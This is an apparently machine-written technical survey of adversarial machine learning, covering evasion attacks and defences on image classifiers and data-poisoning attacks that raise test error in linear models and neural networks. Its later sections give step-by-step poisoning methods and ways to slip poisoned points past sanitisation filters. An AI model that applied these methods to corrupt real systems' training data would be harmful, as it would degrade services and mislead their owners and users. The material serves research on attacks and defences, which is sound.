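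The fooling rate also differs slightly from the error rate because it includes images the network already misclassified, a few of which might change to the correct class. This should be rare with 1,000 classes, and if it never happened, the error rate would be at least as high as the fooling rate.

The patterns worked on images and networks that had not been used to compute them. On GoogLeNet, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled the network on more than 30% of validation images. The pattern computed for VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks at least 53% of the time, though the rate was about 40% for some other pairs of networks.

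Extra dimensions help because the pushes required for different images don't have to oppose each other. On a line, there are only two directions, and equal pushes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose instead that images fall into 100 groups, each group needs a push of length d to cross a boundary, and the 100 directions are all perpendicular. The sum of the 100 pushes moves every group across, and its length is only 10d because the squared lengths of perpendicular pushes add.

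In real networks the directions overlap, which makes the attacker's task even easier. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that pushed each of many images across the boundary, and found that most of these changes lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. They compared changes with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. A random change fooled the network CaffeNet on 10% of images. A random change within a 100-dimensional version of the subspace fooled it on 38%, and the computed pattern fooled it on 85%. The subspace therefore explains part of the effect, and the choice of direction within it explains the rest.

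High dimension isn't sufficient by itself. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary however many features it uses, so shifting every input the same way can only push one class across while it moves the other away, as in one dimension. The number of classes also affects how many errors a shift can cause. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their patterns made classifiers assign most images to a few "dominant" labels. If a pattern sends every image to one label, the images that belong to that class are still classified correctly. Those images make up half of a balanced test set with two classes, but only 0.1% of one with 1,000.

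Retraining on such patterns helped only a little. The researchers trained one network for five more passes through the training data, adding one of ten precomputed patterns to about half of the images. A new pattern computed against the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

### Accuracy against attack strength

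Error under attack depends on the budget B, so a single error rate can't fully describe a classifier. Researchers instead plot accuracy against B, which Biggio and Roli call a security evaluation curve. For the ten points with separate budgets, accuracy starts at 100% and drops by 10 percentage points at each tenth, reaching zero at 1.0. The area under this curve is 0.55, the points' average distance to the boundary. Multiplying by ten gives 5.5, the shared budget needed to move all ten points across.

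Which of two classifiers is better can depend on whether anyone will attack and how strongly, because their curves can cross. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a defended one with 93.68%. Under attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255, the ordinary network's accuracy falls to 0.0% and the defended one's to 73.71%.

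Testers can draw such a curve by rerunning an attack at many budgets or by searching for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, used a binary search, which halves the range of possible budgets at each trial. Testers can also use the curve to check the attack. An attacker with an unlimited budget could replace any image with one from another class, so accuracy must eventually fall to zero as the budget grows. If it levels off above zero, the attack is missing errors that exist.

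### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one defence kept 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step gradient attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, which has become the standard test. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

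Two of the four attacks are versions of APGD, the form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. One raises the usual training loss. This can fail if a network multiplies all its scores by a large constant, because the loss may become so flat that its gradient rounds to zero. The other version therefore uses a ratio of score differences, which rescaling doesn't affect, and targets particular wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, so it can expose defences that merely hide them.

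RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack. In its results, four published defences keep less than 1.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which shows why a common test was necessary. RobustBench also tries to exclude models that only obstruct gradient attacks, for example by having zero gradients, unless they have provable guarantees.

AutoAttack can still miss errors, so the leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy under any known attack. MeanSparse is added to already defended networks to remove small deviations from the average in their internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy fell to 73.10% when testers ran APGD using a smooth substitute for that step to compute gradients. The network it was meant to improve has a higher accuracy, 73.71%.

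*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) nevertheless gives the uncorrected 75.28% as the best CIFAR-10 result, whereas RobustBench ranks the 73.71% model first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack, which is higher than 73.71% but isn't on the leaderboard. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the highest score in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%. That model also uses MeanSparse, so a stronger attack might lower its score as well. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0% with a much larger model that Bunzel doesn't include.

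| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First on the leaderboard (RobustBench) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | First on the leaderboard (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% |
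| ImageNet, 4/255 | One-billion-parameter vision transformer (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

An attacker who can alter every input within these budgets can thus make an undefended network misclassify every input, and make even the best defended networks misclassify at least a quarter of them. The top CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has an error of at least 26.3% under attack. Of that, 6.3 points are errors the network makes without any attack, and the other 20 points come from images that the attacker pushes across a decision boundary.

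### Adversarial training

Every defended model in the table learned from adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. With θ as the network's parameters, the training problem is

minimise over θ the sum, over all training examples, of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ B.

The inner maximum is the error under attack, measured by the loss L instead of the number of errors. Each training step uses an attack such as projected gradient descent to alter the current batch of images, then updates the network's parameters to classify the altered images correctly. The attack only approximates the maximum, so the network may remain vulnerable to stronger attacks.

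Adversarial training is slow because an attack of ten gradient steps adds ten forward and backward passes through the network to every update. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with three-step attacks. Even so, their largest model needed about 12 times the computation of the previous best model.

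Training only on one-step attacks takes less computation, but it can suddenly produce a network that withstands the one-step attack and almost no others. This is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* includes networks trained with the fast gradient sign method at a perturbation size of 12/255 that kept 80.23% accuracy on unaltered images but had 0.00% under AutoAttack, so testing on unaltered images alone would not have revealed the problem. A fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) failed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Only a multi-step method that took several times as much computation did better in that comparison.

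Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points for 41 CIFAR-10 models and 8.5 points for 30 ImageNet models. These losses are estimates, because the ordinary accuracies came from published figures with varying training methods. Because of this loss, a system that faces few attacks could make more errors in total with the defence than without it.

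More data reduces this loss. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different shares of images from a generative model. With no generated images, its accuracy was 77.16% without attack and 56.85% under a 40-step gradient attack. With nine generated images for every real one, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. Giving up ordinary accuracy doesn't necessarily improve robustness. When they raised the weight their training method gave to robustness from 3 to 6, accuracy without attack fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%.

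### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training has no guarantee that a better attack won't find more errors. Randomised smoothing provides one for each input, up to a radius that depends on the input. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies every copy, and returns the most common answer. If the most common class has probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed answer can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

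σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. With p = 0.8, it is only 0.42.

The formula follows from a worst case. Changing the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap. The probability of the original class falls most if the underlying classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, in which case it drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This reaches one half at the guaranteed radius. Because this is the worst case, the guarantee holds for any classifier, including a deep network whose boundary is unknown.

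The classifier can only estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and large radii need many samples. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, which requires 100,000 passes through the network, the guaranteed radius at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. More noise extends the radius but also hides detail in the image, which lowers accuracy even without an attack.

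The guarantee also applies to changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, while the most common benchmarks use ℓ∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a total change with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. To cover every such change with σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier would need p to be at least 0.9997.

A guarantee sets a lower limit on accuracy under attack, while a test with real attacks sets an upper limit. RobustBench includes a small network, defended by a different provable method, for which both limits are known at 8/255. Its accuracy is provably at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduces it to 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 points. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

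## Poisoning linear models to raise their test error

An attacker who can't alter test inputs can still raise a classifier's total error rate by adding points to its training data that move the decision boundary. Researchers developed many of these attacks on linear classifiers, where training usually has a single best solution, so it is possible to calculate how a poisoned point changes that solution.

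### Training inside the attacker's problem

Let D_c be a clean training set of n points, and let D_p be the εn points that the attacker adds, where ε is the poisoning ratio. The attacker's problem is

maximise over D_p the test error of θ̂, where θ̂ = argmin over θ of L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another, here the victim's training. Attackers usually maximise a surrogate loss instead of the number of errors, just as training minimises one. An attacker who doesn't have the real test set can measure the loss on a validation set drawn separately from the same distribution.

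Poisoned points affect the test loss only through the learned weights, so the gradient the attacker needs is the product of how the test loss changes with the weights and how the weights change with the poisoned point. The first factor is easy to compute, but the second is hard because the weights have no explicit formula and are defined only as the solution of the training problem.

A very simple spam filter might give each email a suspicion score and set its threshold at the average score of its 100 training emails. An attacker supplies three of the emails, and the other 97 have an average score of 0. Raising one poisoned score by 1 raises the threshold by 0.01, whatever the other scores are. Three poisoned emails with scores of 10 each raise it to 0.3, and the training method doesn't prevent the attacker from using scores of 1,000. For most classifiers, the effect of moving a poisoned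 point also depends on where it is and on all the other training points.

### Flipping labels

In the simplest attack, the attacker gives ordinary examples the wrong labels and adds them to the training set, without calculating their effect on test error. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, explain that flipped labels skew the decision boundary, but the attacker must control many points, and so many wrong labels may make the victim suspicious.

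An attacker should be able to raise test error more by choosing which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes Xiao and Eckert's attack, which searches for the flips that maximise a classifier's error. It favours mislabelled points that the clean model fits badly but the poisoned model would fit well.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested a version of this attack on the Enron spam data, using the word counts of 4,137 training emails. The attacker could add the test emails to the training set with their labels flipped, which should be a large advantage. With 3% poison, the test error rose by only about 2 percentage points, even though the defender used just one filter against suspicious data. Attacks that also changed the word counts raised the error by 15 to 20 points against a wider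 range of filters.

### Following the gradient through training

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) showed how to optimise the features of a poisoned point. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where f(x) is the score and y is +1 or −1 for the two classes. The loss is zero for any point on the correct side of the boundary with a score of at least 1 in size. The trained weights depend only on points that are exactly at this margin or fall short of it.

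This structure lets the attacker calculate how the weights respond. If a poisoned point moves very slightly, the points exactly at the margin have to stay there, so y·f(x) must remain equal to 1 for each of them. These requirements, together with a balance condition between the classes, form a system of linear equations. Its solution gives the rate at which the weights change. The attack then proceeds as follows:

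1. Copy a training point from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data and this point.
3. Solve the linear equations and compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the point's features.
4. Move the point a small distance along the gradient, then retrain and repeat until the loss stops rising.

The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same points remain at the margin. The poisoned point's starting position also matters, because if the point ends up beyond the margin on the side that matches its label, it no longer affects the weights and the attack stops.

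Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they illustrated, adding a single point raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the point's label without altering its image produced a much lower error. The attack changed the image visibly. A 7 labelled "1" lost the slant of its lower stroke and looked more like a 1.

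These are large effects for one point, but the training sets were tiny, the defender did not filter the data, and the error varied considerably between runs. Koh and colleagues could barely raise the error with 3% poison when the training set had 13,007 images of 1s and 7s and the defender used filters.

### Undoing the training steps

The same idea works for other models with smooth losses. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to a poisoned point x_p gives

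dθ̂/dx_p = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂x_p,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. In the threshold example, the training loss is half the summed squared distance from the threshold to the scores. H is then 100 and the mixed derivative is −1, which gives the response of 0.01.

A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries, or 25 million for 5,000 word weights, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. Attackers can avoid the full inversion by solving a smaller set of equations approximately, but they still need to train the model almost exactly to its optimum. The formula assumes the gradient is zero, so it can be inaccurate if training stops early.

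Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this requirement with back-gradient optimisation. Their method treats the learned weights as the result of a fixed number of gradient steps, not as an exact minimum. It applies the chain rule backwards from the final weights and adds up the poisoned point's effect on each step. This calculation needs the weights at every step. Storing them all would take a lot of memory, so the method recomputes them by undoing the training steps one at a time.

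For logistic regression, 100 steps were enough. The researchers trained it and another linear classifier on 100 emails from Spambase, a standard set of 4,601 emails. When the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, the error of both classifiers rose to as much as 30%. Poisoning points computed against one classifier had a very similar effect on the other, so an attacker may not need to know which one the victim uses. The method also works on neural networks.

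Poisoning fewer than 6% of the training points almost doubled logistic regression's error on all ten handwritten digits. Random label flips did much less damage.

### Filters for suspicious data

These attacks don't have to produce ordinary-looking data. A point that shifts the boundary a long way is likely to be unusual, so defenders can try to remove unusual points before training, a defence called data sanitisation. Koh and colleagues tested five filters, each removing the most suspicious 5% of every class.

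| Filter | Points it removes | How poisoned points pass |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Far from the centroid (average point) of their class | The attacker keeps them within the allowed distance |
| Slab | Far from their class centroid, measured along the line between the two centroids | The attacker keeps them within the allowed distance |
| Loss | Badly fitted by a model trained on all the data | A cluster pulls the model towards itself, which lowers its loss |
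| SVD | Far outside the few directions that account for most of the data | A cluster can become part of those directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Other poisoned points are close by |

A small group of points can change what the last three filters flag as unusual. A single email with a strange combination of words has no near neighbours, and fitting it barely reduces the model's total training loss. If there are several dozen similar emails, each has near neighbours, and fitting one fits the rest as well, which reduces the loss more. The attacker can therefore hide unusual points by placing them close together.

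Clustering does little against the L2 and slab filters, because a few points can't move a centroid far. If 3% poison all goes into one of two equally large classes, it makes up just under 6% of that class and can move the centroid by only about 6% of the filter's radius. Since the filters' limits hardly move, the attacker can calculate them in advance and use them as constraints when optimising for the most damaging points that the filters would accept.

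The defence still needs the L2 filter, because without it the attacker could place points arbitrarily far away and change the model as much as they liked. The slab and loss filters each reduced the error from one of the attacks by a few percentage points, while the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters had almost no effect.

### Why two distinct points can be enough

Koh and colleagues proved that an effective attack on a two-class SVM can cluster its poisoned points instead of spreading them out. An attacker can use copies of just two points, one from each class, to produce any weights that many different poisoned points could produce.

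The proof relies on training ending when all the gradients sum to zero. The poisoned points affect the final weights only through what their gradients add to this sum. For a point x with label y that falls short of the margin, the gradient of the hinge loss is −y·x. Three such points with the same label at (1, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 0) therefore add the same total as three copies of their average, (2, 2). Points beyond the margin add nothing, so the attacker can leave them out.

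The average also has to pass the filters, which it does if the allowed region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The L2, slab, loss and SVD filters all have convex regions, and repeated points pass the nearest-neighbour filter automatically. The result also holds for logistic regression, where the replacement is a weighted average.

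The theorem assumes that the allowed region stays fixed when the attacker replaces the points, and it may require a fractional number of copies. With k classes, the attacker may need up to k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 when the classes are the ten digits.

To get past a defender who deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy. Word counts are harder to handle because they must be whole numbers. If the optimisation produces a count of 0.1, the attacker can round it up to 1 with probability 0.1 and down to 0 otherwise. This preserves the average count but raises its average square from 0.01 to 0.1. Over thousands of words, these increases can push an email outside the L2 filter's limit. Koh and colleagues therefore included the expected effect of rounding in the constraint, and used two or three copies of each rounded email to keep the points clustered.

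### The influence and min-max attacks

The influence attack combines these ideas with the Hessian formula. It is named after influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one training point would affect a trained model. After every gradient step, the attacker moves each poisoned point back to the nearest position that the L2 and slab filters allow. Optimising two points instead of more than a hundred saves computation. The hinge loss needs smoothing first, because its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the Hessian would otherwise be of little use.

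On the Enron data, 3% poison raised the test error from 3% to 18%, or to 21% if the attacker recalculated the filters' limits during the attack. A basic version, without clustering, smoothing or the allowance for rounding, never raised the error above 10%. The full attack was slow, and Koh and colleagues did not run it on the much larger IMDB data, which has 25,000 training reviews that the classifier labels as positive or negative.

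Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had already found a way to avoid differentiating through training. If the training set is large enough, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data. That in turn can't exceed the clean loss plus the loss on the poisoned points. The attacker can therefore aim to maximise this combined loss, which is the same quantity that the defender minimises:

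max over D_p, min over θ, of L(θ; D_c) + ε·L(θ; D_p),

where each L is an average over its own set of points.

When the loss is convex, the attacker can tackle this by swapping the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights, the best poisoned point is the allowed point with the highest loss. The min-max attack finds this point, adds it to the poisoned set, takes one training step and repeats. On the IMDB data, Steinhardt and colleagues raised the test error from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data, despite the L2 and slab filters.

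This attack can fail because the poisoned points alone can produce a high combined loss. If the model never fits those points, it may still classify clean data well, and the loss filter can easily detect them. On the Enron data, the loss filter held the test error to 10.0%. Koh and colleagues solved this problem with an idea from their third attack.

### Decoy weights

The bilevel problem is hard because the attacker doesn't know which weights training will produce. The KKT attack avoids this difficulty by first picking decoy weights with a high test error, then looking for poisoned points that make training produce them. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, equations that hold at the solution of an optimisation problem.

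In the threshold example, the attacker might choose a decoy threshold of 0.3. Training ends when the differences between the threshold and all the scores sum to zero. At 0.3, the 97 clean emails contribute 97 × 0.3 = 29.1, so the three poisoned emails have to contribute −29.1, and each needs a score of 10. If a filter removes every score above 5, the highest threshold the attacker can reach is 0.15.

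For an SVM, the attacker looks for a poisoned point in each class, x₊ and x₋, that makes the following expression as close to zero as possible:

g − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ.

Here θ is the decoy, g is the average gradient of the clean data at the decoy, ε₊ and ε₋ are the amounts of poison in each class, and λθ comes from a penalty on large weights. The attacker no longer has to retrain the model at every step. Once the attacker fixes ε₊ and ε₋, the problem is convex and standard software solves it quickly. The attacker can also require both points to have low loss under the decoy weights, so that they pass the loss filter if training ends near the decoy.

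A good decoy has to be harmful, but if it fits the clean data very badly, a small amount of poison won't be enough to move the trained model to it. Koh and colleagues generated candidates by taking test examples that the clean model fitted poorly, giving them the wrong labels, adding several copies to the clean data and training on the result. Because the clean model already leaned towards those wrong labels, the new weights should still fit the clean data fairly well. For Enron they produced 99 candidates and kept 48, discarding those that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another candidate. Attacks that fell short of a very harmful decoy sometimes worked better than attacks that reached a less harmful one.

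Decoy weights also improve the min-max attack. At each step, the attacker now considers only points with a low loss under the decoy weights, and looks for the one with the highest loss under the current weights. Such points pull the model towards the decoy, and their loss falls as the model gets closer to it.

| Attack with 3% poison (Koh and colleagues) | Enron test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron | IMDB test error |
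|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.9% | – | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | not run |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Min-max with decoy weights | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

Each error rate under attack is the lowest across the five filters, so the attacker does at least this well whichever filter the defender chooses. The defender used only one filter at a time, and a combination might have removed more of the poison. On Enron, 3% poison is 124 emails, which raised the number of errors on 1,035 test emails from about 30 to about 245.

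The attacker also had several advantages in these tests, including knowing the clean training data, the test set and the training method. When the researchers changed the victim's loss function or replaced exact training with a single pass through the data, the attacks mostly still worked, except against the loss filter, which then reduced the damage considerably. To pass that filter, the attacker has to predict how well the victim's model will fit the poisoned points.

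### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation seems a natural defence against poisoning because it is a common way to limit the effect of individual training points. The defender adds a penalty such as (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, which keeps the weights small. A larger λ should make it harder for a few poisoned points to change the model.

Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation could make their attacks more damaging. They computed the attacks on Enron for a regularisation strength of λ = 0.09, then varied the victim's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. When the victim used the L2 filter, test error generally rose with λ. If the attacks worked by exploiting overfitting, stronger regularisation should have weakened them. The researchers suggest that a heavily regularised model has too little freedom to fit both the poisoned and the clean points, so it fits the clean ones less well.

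Reducing regularisation wasn't a reliable defence either. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. Stronger regularisation could also help the loss filter, because it changed the victim's model enough to expose some poisoned points. The best setting therefore depends on both the filter and the attack, but a defender usually knows only the filter.

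### More loss without more errors

All the gradient-based attacks maximise a loss instead of the number of errors. Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) illustrate the difference clearly in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points, with labels split equally between two classes, and chooses the points' features to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data. The features can take any value between the lowest and highest in the training set, and the victim uses no filter.

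The researchers tested this attack on eight data sets, randomly splitting each into training and test data five times. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the attack removed on three of them: Spambase, measurements for detecting forged banknotes, and breast cancer biopsies.

| Poisoning ratio (Moreira Costa and colleagues) | Spambase | Banknote | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
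| 5% | 26.0 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 26.7 | 17.6 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 26.5 | 21.8 | 7.4 |
| 20% | 26.7 | 28.7 | 9.9 |

On the banknote and biopsy datasets, more poison caused more errors. On Spambase, 5% poison did nearly all the damage, and quadrupling it lowered accuracy by less than one more point, although the loss the attacker was maximising still rose from about 908 to 998.

The logistic loss for an input is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to its correct class. Suppose the attacker can lower p from 0.4 to 0.1 for one email, or from 0.6 to 0.4 for another. The first change adds 1.39 to the loss but no error, because the model already got that email wrong. The second causes a new error but adds only 0.41 to the loss, so an attacker who maximises the loss will choose the first.

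Moreira Costa and colleagues give this as one reason for the plateau, and add that training loss and test loss need not change together. Their results also suggest a possible explanation that is more specific. With at least 10% poison, the correlation between predicted and true classes on Spambase was close to zero. A classifier that labels every email as legitimate has no such correlation and gets 39% of the emails wrong, because 39% are spam. If the poisoned classifier was close to this state, more poison could make its wrong answers more confident without adding many new ones.

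An attacker can reduce this problem by using the loss to generate several candidate attacks, then choosing the one that causes the most validation errors. The KKT attack similarly screens decoy weights by their test error.

The attacks in the table may also fall short of the highest possible loss, because the researchers found them with a local search from five starting points. They then ran a global solver on one division of each data set, but none of the 128 hour-long runs proved that an attack was optimal. At 5% poison, the solver's best upper limit on the loss was 6% above the loss from the strongest attack found on Spambase, and 62% above it on the biopsies. Attacks that cause a higher loss could therefore exist, especially on the biopsies, but they wouldn't necessarily cause more test errors.

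## Poisoning neural networks to raise their test error

Adding 3% poisoned data to a linear spam filter's training set can raise its test error by about 20 percentage points. Neural networks are harder to damage. In 2022, an attack designed for full-sized image datasets lowered one small network's accuracy by about 1 percentage point at the same poisoning ratio. Later attacks have lowered image classifiers' accuracy by 10 to 14 points.

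### Why the attacks on linear models don't carry over

Attacks on linear models calculate how the single best solution to the training problem moves when a poisoned example changes. A neural network's training loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights, the order of the data and when training stops. Poison computed for one set of trained weights may therefore have little effect on a network that ends up with different weights. The min-max attack also swaps the maximum and the minimum, which relies on a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

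Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tried the older attacks on models trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. One model was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters all over an image. With 3% poison, the back-gradient attack lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, and the original min-max attack raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Even adding as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones lowered the CNN's accuracy by just 0.07 points.

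Earlier results looked better partly because the training sets were small. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the back-gradient attack on a network with 1,000 training images. When Lu and colleagues held the poisoning ratio at 3% and enlarged the training set, two of the older attacks became less effective.

These attacks were also slow, which was not apparent when they were tested on small training sets. The attacker optimises poisoned examples one at a time and needs 30 of them for 1,000 clean images, but 1,260 for the 42,000 that Lu and colleagues used. With 42,000 images, the back-gradient attack on the CNN took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days.

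### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best response. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the victim follows by training on it. To plan for the victim's response, the attacker needs to know how the victim's weights will change when the poison changes.

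If the attacker holds those weights fixed, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison is zero and gives no direction to move in. Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA) uses the total derivative, which includes the victim's response:

dL_val/dx_p = −(∂²L_train/∂x_p∂θ) · H⁻¹ · ∇_θ L_val.

Here x_p is the poison, θ the victim's weights, and H the Hessian of the training loss. The factors, from right to left, describe how the validation loss changes with the weights, how the weights respond to a change in the training loss's gradient, and how the poison changes that gradient. The influence attack on linear models multiplies the same factors but first trains the victim to its optimum. TGDA computes them at the victim's current weights, where the formula is only approximate, and updates the poison and the victim in turn.

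TGDA computes H⁻¹ · ∇_θ L_val with the conjugate gradient method, which uses only Hessian-vector products, so it never builds the full Hessian. Each product takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

The attacker also avoids optimising images one by one. A second network, the generator, takes clean training images with their labels and returns altered images, which keep the same labels. The attack proceeds as follows:

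1. Train the generator to reproduce its input, so that its first poisoned images look like clean ones.
2. Compute the total derivative and change the generator's weights by one step that raises the validation loss.
3. Let a simulated victim take 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train a new victim from scratch on the final data to measure the damage.

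Because the attacker optimises the generator's weights, the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisoned images. The first step strengthened the attack as well as affecting the images' appearance. Without it, the CNN lost 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

| Attack on MNIST with 3% poison (Lu and colleagues, 2022) | Accuracy lost, logistic regression | Accuracy lost, CNN | Time to attack the CNN |
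|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.01 | – |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.42 | 63 hours |
| Min-max with decoy weights | 2.79 | 0.06 | 246 hours |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.09 | 2,153 hours |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.11 | 75 hours |

On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. These losses are small compared with those of linear models, but the networks made few errors before the attack. TGDA roughly doubled the error rate on both datasets, from 0.87% to 1.98% for the MNIST network and from 5.05% to 10.59% for ResNet-18.

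The order of play also mattered. When the victim led and the attacker followed, the CNN's accuracy fell by only 0.47 points. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can prepare poison against a substitute, but the choice of substitute makes a large difference. Poison prepared against the CNN lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, slightly more than poison prepared against logistic regression itself. Poison prepared against logistic regression lowered the CNN's accuracy by only 0.27 points.

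### Gradient Canceling

These results left open whether the attacks were poorly optimised or whether poisoning can have only a limited effect on a network. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared TGDA with an attacker who overwrites the weights directly. Changing the MNIST network's weights by half their size lowered its accuracy by 24.78 points. TGDA had changed them by about three quarters of their size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points. Very harmful weights therefore lie close to the clean ones, but it is difficult for the attacker to make training reach them.

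Gradient Canceling starts from such harmful weights, which direct corruption supplies, and works backwards to the poison. It generalises the KKT attack on linear models. Let w be the target weights, g(μ) the average gradient of the clean data at w, and g(ν) the average gradient of the poison there. Training can come to rest at w only if the two cancel:

g(μ) + ε·g(ν) = 0.

The attacker starts with copies of random clean images and changes their pixels, but not their labels, to make the length of this sum as small as possible. As in the KKT attack, the search doesn't require retraining the victim model.

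At 3% poison, one poisoned image has to offset about 33 clean ones, so the average poisoned gradient must be about 33 times as large as the average clean gradient. Even if the gradients cancel perfectly at weights w, a neural network would stay at w only if training reached it, and training that starts from random weights may settle elsewhere.

### How much poison the target weights require

For some target weights, cancelling the clean gradient takes a minimum amount of poison, whatever kind is used. Lu and colleagues derived this minimum for logistic regression.

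Let t be an example's score under the target weights, with its sign chosen so that t is positive if the classification is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Taking the dot product of its gradient with w gives

−t / (1 + eᵗ).

This number measures how the loss would change if all the weights were scaled up by the same factor. It is positive for a misclassified example, whose loss would rise, and negative for a correctly classified one, whose loss would fall.

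If the two gradients cancel, their dot products with w also cancel, so ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ + ε⟨w, g(ν)⟩ = 0. Harmful weights misclassify many clean examples, which tends to make the first term positive. The second term, which comes from the poison, must then be negative, and there is a limit to how negative it can be. A poisoned example contributes almost nothing if its score is near zero, or if its score is so high that the model already fits it and its gradient is tiny.

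The most negative contribution lies in between. Setting the derivative of t/(1 + eᵗ) to zero gives (t − 1)eᵗ = 1, which has the solution t ≈ 1.28. At that score the contribution is −(t − 1), or about −0.28. The exact value of 0.28 is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of u·eᵘ. No poisoned example can contribute less than −W(1/e), whatever its features or label, so the poisoning ratio has to be at least

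τ = max(⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / W(1/e), 0).

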